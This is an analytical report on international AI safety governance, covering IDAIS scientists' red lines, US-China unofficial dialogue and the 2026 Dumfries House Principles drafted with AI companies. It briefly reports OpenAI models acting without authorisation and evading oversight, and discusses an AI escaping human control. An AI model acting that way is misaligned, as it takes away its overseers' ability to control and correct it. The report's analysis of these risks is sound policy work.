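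The shutdown proposal came closest to becoming law in California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Sixteen companies accepted a weaker, voluntary version at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. One was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier. The two decisions may be connected, but the British and South Korean governments were also asking companies to sign at the time.

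There are no binding international red lines for AI. The scientists in Beijing proposed a rule against autonomous self-improvement. Two and a half years later, in September 2026, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* was still urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

The spending target has fared worst, as no leading developer has publicly committed a third of its research budget to safety. OpenAI had already promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

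Saad Siddiqui, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, acknowledged in an interview with the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) that binding regulation of companies had slowed over the previous year and enthusiasm for safety summits had faded. His organisation runs IDAIS, so he had good reason to sound more optimistic. In London a few weeks later, the scientists asked for testing requirements in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". That October, Reuters reported that about 400 researchers had since called for an international body to enforce safety standards (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

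### The argument over unofficial talks

Supporters of Track II dialogue often cite the Cold War. IDAIS's Beijing statement, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe by coordinating internationally, and that humanity needed to do so again. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who signed the statement, told Euronews (2025) after a 2025 conference on safety research that the researchers' joint work was "a promising sign" in an era of "geopolitical fragmentation".

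The Ditchley meeting supports this argument up to a point. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on compulsory audits and shutdown procedures while their governments could agree only on general language. Diplomats who later want a specific proposal have one that experts from both sides have already accepted. But the scientists could go further partly because they didn't have to carry out their proposals or defend them to voters, ministers or shareholders.

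Former American officials made a less idealistic case for talking in July 2026, arguing that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They were discussing official talks, but scientists can also learn what worries their counterparts, even if neither side trusts the other. China can learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

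The main objection is that the signatories' demand binds nobody. Four prominent Chinese scientists signed it in 2023, and it could have stopped frontier AI development, but their signatures were a very poor guide to Chinese policy. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a worldwide "pacing" of frontier AI in September 2026, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

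Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Three years of agreement among scientists had not prevented the US and Chinese governments from moving further apart in official forums.

It is harder to judge how much access the Chinese participants have to decision-makers. According to IDAIS, which organised the meetings, the scientists met senior Chinese officials during the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. IDAIS does not name the officials. Some later signatories have plausible connections to decision-makers. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and two signatories in Shanghai worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

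Those connections make such people worth talking to but make their views harder to interpret. An outsider cannot tell whether a participant is passing the scientists' concerns to the government, the government's position to the scientists, or neither. I think the Chinese signatures are better evidence of what leading researchers in China believe than of what the government might accept.

Official talks have since resumed. The American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to hold a new round on AI safety, and in September they discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that mistrust remained an obstacle. In November, the intergovernmental *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) credited policymakers, researchers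 and companies with laying "the groundwork for concrete cooperation". IDAIS may deserve some of that credit, but by 2026 both Washington and Beijing had their own reasons to worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks.

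## The King's AI meeting and the Dumfries House Principles, 2026

King Charles III began the process that led to the Dumfries House Principles on 17 September 2026, when he convened about 30 people at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. Ditchley organised the meeting, ran confidential talks over the next eleven weeks and published the ten principles on 4 December. People from several companies that build frontier AI helped to develop the principles. No such company had signed the scientists' statement of 2023, which made far more specific demands.

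### Who was at Dumfries House

Politico reported the plans in early September, before anyone had announced the meeting. One anonymous source named three guests: Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis, the founder and chairman of Google DeepMind; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. Stan noted in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (2026) that none of the three confirmed this.

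Huang and Hassabis did attend, and a press photograph shows them walking to the meeting with the King. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, were also there, according to *The king and AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That report described an Anthropic representative only as "expected", but Anthropic was represented, according to a palace statement cited in Stan's *We will not lose control of our destiny* (2026). The reports do not name the representative.

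Benanti's attendance is less certain. *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2026) listed "the Pope's advisor" among those present without giving a name. The advisor was probably Benanti, given the earlier report that he was invited.

The Foundation's account, D'Cruz's *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), mentions civil society representatives but names no organisations. News reports name only a handful of the roughly 30 guests, mostly people from AI companies, so it is hard to judge how well other interests were represented.

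### The King's request and Huang's reply

In his opening speech, the King called the development of AI "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and warned of "existential dangers" if it fell into the wrong hands. "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" he asked. He expressed these views although a royal official had told Politico that he would "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate" and would not offer his own.

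He wanted the guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI and how to "build international cooperation and consensus" on developing it safely. He named no company or country and did not say whether development should slow down.

That was the main dispute in the industry at the time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had recently resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by proposing a coordinated slowdown. The day before the meeting, OpenAI reported six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, including acting without authorisation and evading oversight.

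Huang, who had criticised the call for a slowdown, spoke after the King. He said that if a product is not yet safe, its maker should "hold it back and keep engineering". In his view, each company should develop its own technology safely and test it properly before releasing it.

This has a practical advantage over Amodei's proposal, because a company can hold back a product without waiting for its competitors or China to agree. But it doesn't address the damage a model can do before its release, while its developer is still training or testing it. A company that holds back alone may also lose customers to a less careful rival, which is a reason to coordinate. Huang's company sells chips to AI developers and would probably lose sales in a slowdown.

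Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence was a few years away, and Friar called for joint work on safety. Stan reported that the executives made no public commitments that day.

### Eleven weeks of confidential talks

Ditchley's conferences normally end without a text for participants to approve. Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that this time the discussions continued, and that Ditchley developed the wording in confidential talks with participants. Ditchley has not said publicly who drafted the text or which passages changed.

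The King's speech at Buckingham Palace on 4 December is the most informative account of the talks. He said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", along with "a remarkable willingness to listen", but did not say what people had disagreed about. The published text would read the same whether a company had insisted on removing a promise to pause dangerous work, for example, or nobody had ever proposed one.

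Arroyo said that the gathering "would not have been possible" without the King's "unique convening power", which is plausible. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that Buckingham Palace has a certain cachet, and that Britain benefits from having a voice in AI without being one of the two leading powers. An invitation from the King is also harder for a chief executive to refuse than one from a think tank, though accepting it commits a company to very little.

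The Ditchley Foundation says participants in the work included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which are American or American-owned. It also mentions "other major technology companies", which could include some from elsewhere, but no report mentions a Chinese developer in the talks. On the evidence so far, the talks came less close to the international consensus the King hoped for than the scientists did in 2023, when four of the signatories worked at Chinese institutions.

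### The ten principles

The list below shortens some of the principles. Quotation marks show the original wording, as given in *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) in The New Statesman, the Ghanaian newspaper, not the British magazine of the same name.

1. AI is an "essential engine" of humanity's progress.
2. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense."
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
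4. People with power over AI have responsibilities and should have to answer for how they use it.
5. "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate."
6. All ten cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design".
8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more opportunities for "fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity".
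10. AI can and should bring more of the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

The first principle is a claim about the world, not a rule that anyone could break. A company could cite it as a reason to move quickly, and a critic could cite the second principle as a reason to slow down. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either takes priority.

The principles on work and education combine a prediction ("can") with a recommendation ("should"), and it is unclear whom the recommendation is for. A law firm, not OpenAI, decides whether the firm stops hiring graduates, and no law firm appears among the named contributors. "Burdens" could mean lost jobs, higher electricity bills or the cost of preventing accidents, and each would fall on different people.

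The King's influence is easiest to see on the environment. He has campaigned on it for decades, and in September he told the executives that AI must remain in the service of "humanity, community and the natural world". But the subject might have come up without him, because data centres use so much electricity and water.

### Prudence at the frontier

Huang and Amodei could both accept the second principle without changing anything they had said in September, because almost nobody would argue against prudence. Huang could say that holding back an unsafe product is prudent, and Amodei could say the same of slowing the whole industry.

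The document is a little more specific about risk. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), it says developers must address the technology's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". A developer who dismissed such risks as science fiction would be at odds with the document. People from Nvidia and Amazon were involved in the text, which gives this wording some significance. But "address" could mean anything from stopping a project to adding a page to a safety report.

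A company that finds its newest model evading oversight, as OpenAI did, could stop training, keep the model for internal use, or release it with extra monitoring and publish an account of what happened. Any of these might be called prudent. To rule one out, the principle would need a threshold, meaning a capability or type of behaviour that requires the developer to take a specific action. None of the reports on the Principles mentions such a threshold.

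The Principles also mention no outside judge of whether a developer has been prudent enough. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, wrote that they create no enforcement mechanism, so in practice each developer decides for itself. The 2023 scientists wanted regulators to decide.

There is a case for broad wording, because a technical threshold written in December 2026 might be out of date within months, and the law has long relied on general terms such as "reasonable care". But judges have defined that phrase over many years by deciding cases and publishing their reasons. "Prudence" has no judge or cases to define it, so each company will decide for itself what it means.

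American officials have sought more specific commitments. In September the White House and leading developers agreed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its AI task force has since set deadlines, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Developers are to have internal safety teams and arrangements for third-party evaluation by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing a deadline are not known, and a safety team can exist without having any power. Outsiders could at least check whether the team exists, whereas they have no way to check for "prudence".

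### Accountability where stakes are ultimate

The fifth principle rules out more. AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters report, explains it as humans keeping responsibility for the most consequential decisions. An army would clearly violate it by letting an AI system choose its targets and then saying that nobody was to blame for a massacre because the machine had chosen them. So would a company that released a dangerous model with nobody answerable for the decision.

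The word "ultimate" is unclear. It presumably covers the use of nuclear weapons and threats to human survival. It might also cover a decision to cut off a city's electricity, or a hospital's choice of which patient gets the last intensive-care bed, since a patient's life may depend on it. It is also unclear to whom the responsible person must answer, which matters because a court can send someone to prison, while a board of directors may only be able to accept a resignation.

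Accountability is a different demand from control. Someone controls a system if they can direct or stop it, and is accountable for it if they have to answer for what it does. If an officer switches on an air-defence system that then fires too fast for anyone to intervene, a court martial could hold the officer accountable for the result, even though no human controlled the individual shots. Conversely, a technician might be able to switch a system off but face no consequences for failing to do so.

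Some reports treat accountability and control as the same. ABC News reported that under the principles, humans must always be in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate". LaCasse also describes a guarantee of human control. The reporters may have combined the fifth principle with remarks at the launch, where several speakers talked about control. As worded, though, the principle is about accountability, which is weaker than the "sufficient means of control" that the King had called for in September.

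The difference matters most for the worst risks. If an AI system escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, finding the responsible executive afterwards would be little use. Accountability can still help beforehand by giving executives a reason to insist on a reliable off-switch. But it only does so if they expect to be punished, and the Principles don't provide for any punishment.

### Whether the companies signed

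Press accounts differ on the companies' role. The New Statesman reported that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "agreed to" the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, called the companies "signatories". Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says they "put their names to" a statement of values, and Gibson's headline was *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Reuters wrote only that the guidelines were "developed with" the companies.

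The Ditchley Foundation says only that the palace reception brought together people who had "contributed to the development of the Principles", including participants from the six companies. It does not say that any company signed or adopted the text, and The King's Foundation likewise thanked those who "contributed". Faisal reported that the document has no list of signatories, although the article's headline describes the rules as "agreed with" Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

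I think the evidence supports Ditchley's version. Employees of the six companies helped develop the text, and two of the companies publicly praised it through senior figures, but this doesn't show that any of the six promised to follow it. An employee can help improve a draft without the authority to commit the employer, and people at Ditchley's own conferences attend in a personal capacity.

The principles are voluntary, though LaCasse called their binding nature "unclear". The "UK" in the headline of LaCasse's article is misleading, since a charity published the text and the British government did not negotiate pledges from anyone. British newspapers nicknamed the text the "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, but Magna Carta was legally binding on the king who sealed it.

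Thesis9 argued that people could still quote the principles back at the companies later. This would work best against OpenAI, which has publicly welcomed the principles. A company that sent someone to the talks and then said nothing could reply that it never endorsed them.

### Reactions to the Principles

Hassabis told Reuters that he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about "the values we want to live by". Regulation cannot settle what people want from AI, but it would constrain the company Hassabis leads more than a discussion of values would.

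Hassabis went further than the Principles on one of those questions, AI's "ultimate form", which Ditchley says they cannot resolve. He said developers should build AI as a tool for science and progress, not as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity". A company could therefore try to build a fully autonomous or conscious AI and still say it accepted the Principles, as long as a person remained answerable for it.

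George Osborne, a former British chancellor who heads OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for working with governments, welcomed the Principles on OpenAI's behalf. He said AI developers had a responsibility to make sure that "safety sets the pace of progress and that people are always in control". This is a stronger standard than "prudence", and it is easier to hold OpenAI to it because Osborne spoke for the company. If OpenAI released a model before finishing its safety tests, critics could reasonably quote his statement, which would be more useful to them than any of the ten principles.

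Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave the most practical response. He said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into responsible practice. They would have to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and test and monitor the system as it changes. They would also have to be "equipped to intervene when things go wrong", which adds the control that the fifth principle leaves out. Lazar's version would give an auditor something to look for, such as a named person for each stage and a record of tests, but no one has yet agreed to be audited against it.

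Stuart Russell, one of the conveners of the 2023 meeting, is now president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to The New Statesman, he said that recent cyberattacks and threats to data encryption showed that companies could not go on acting as if they get to decide what happens. He argued that governments should act on the companies' own warnings of existential risks from their products.

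Ditchley responds to this kind of criticism by saying that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". That is a fair reply to complaints that the text has no penalties, because Ditchley never offered it as a law. But it does not answer Russell, because companies will go on deciding until governments pass laws, and principles with no one to judge compliance leave them free to do so. The Principles do not prevent governments from regulating, however, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the launch in the same week that he called for a G20 agreement on human control of AI.

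A related objection is that AI companies helped to write the principles by which the public is supposed to judge them. There are good reasons to involve the companies, since they know what their systems can do and are more likely to follow a text they helped to write. But they also had an interest in keeping it vague, and because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether they did. Here too, the lack of regulatory force is only a partial defence, because Ditchley still presents the text as a standard, describing it as "human values and limits against which we might judge our choices".

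The companies' involvement only partly explains the vagueness. Several leading developers accepted White House commitments with set dates that same autumn, so they will agree to specific steps when a government asks. The King and Ditchley were not in a good position to press them for more, because the King has to stay out of party politics and Ditchley has no power to bind anyone.

Trust in the individual participants is also an issue. On 3 December, the day before the launch, Senator Jack Reed said at a US Senate hearing that Huang could not be trusted to tell the truth. Reed was not talking about the Principles. Huang's honesty doesn't affect whether they are sensible, but it matters in a voluntary system because the public has to rely largely on what executives say about their own companies.

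Meeting in private helps in a first conversation because rivals can explore a compromise without announcing a concession. Privacy is harder to defend for the finished text. Stan observed in September that the meeting came as Britain's formal channels on AI were faltering. A government department proposing rules would normally consult the public and publish a summary of the responses, so that people could see which objections it had rejected. Ditchley can reasonably say that it was not making rules, but if ministers later base policy on the Principles, they will be relying on a text drafted in private.

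Ditchley could reduce this problem by publishing the main disagreements and the proposals that failed, without revealing who said what. It could also ask the six companies individually whether they accept the text. Arroyo called the Principles "the beginning not the end of the AI story" and said that Ditchley would keep supporting international efforts "with a range of partners". The announcement contains no date for reviewing what the companies have done.
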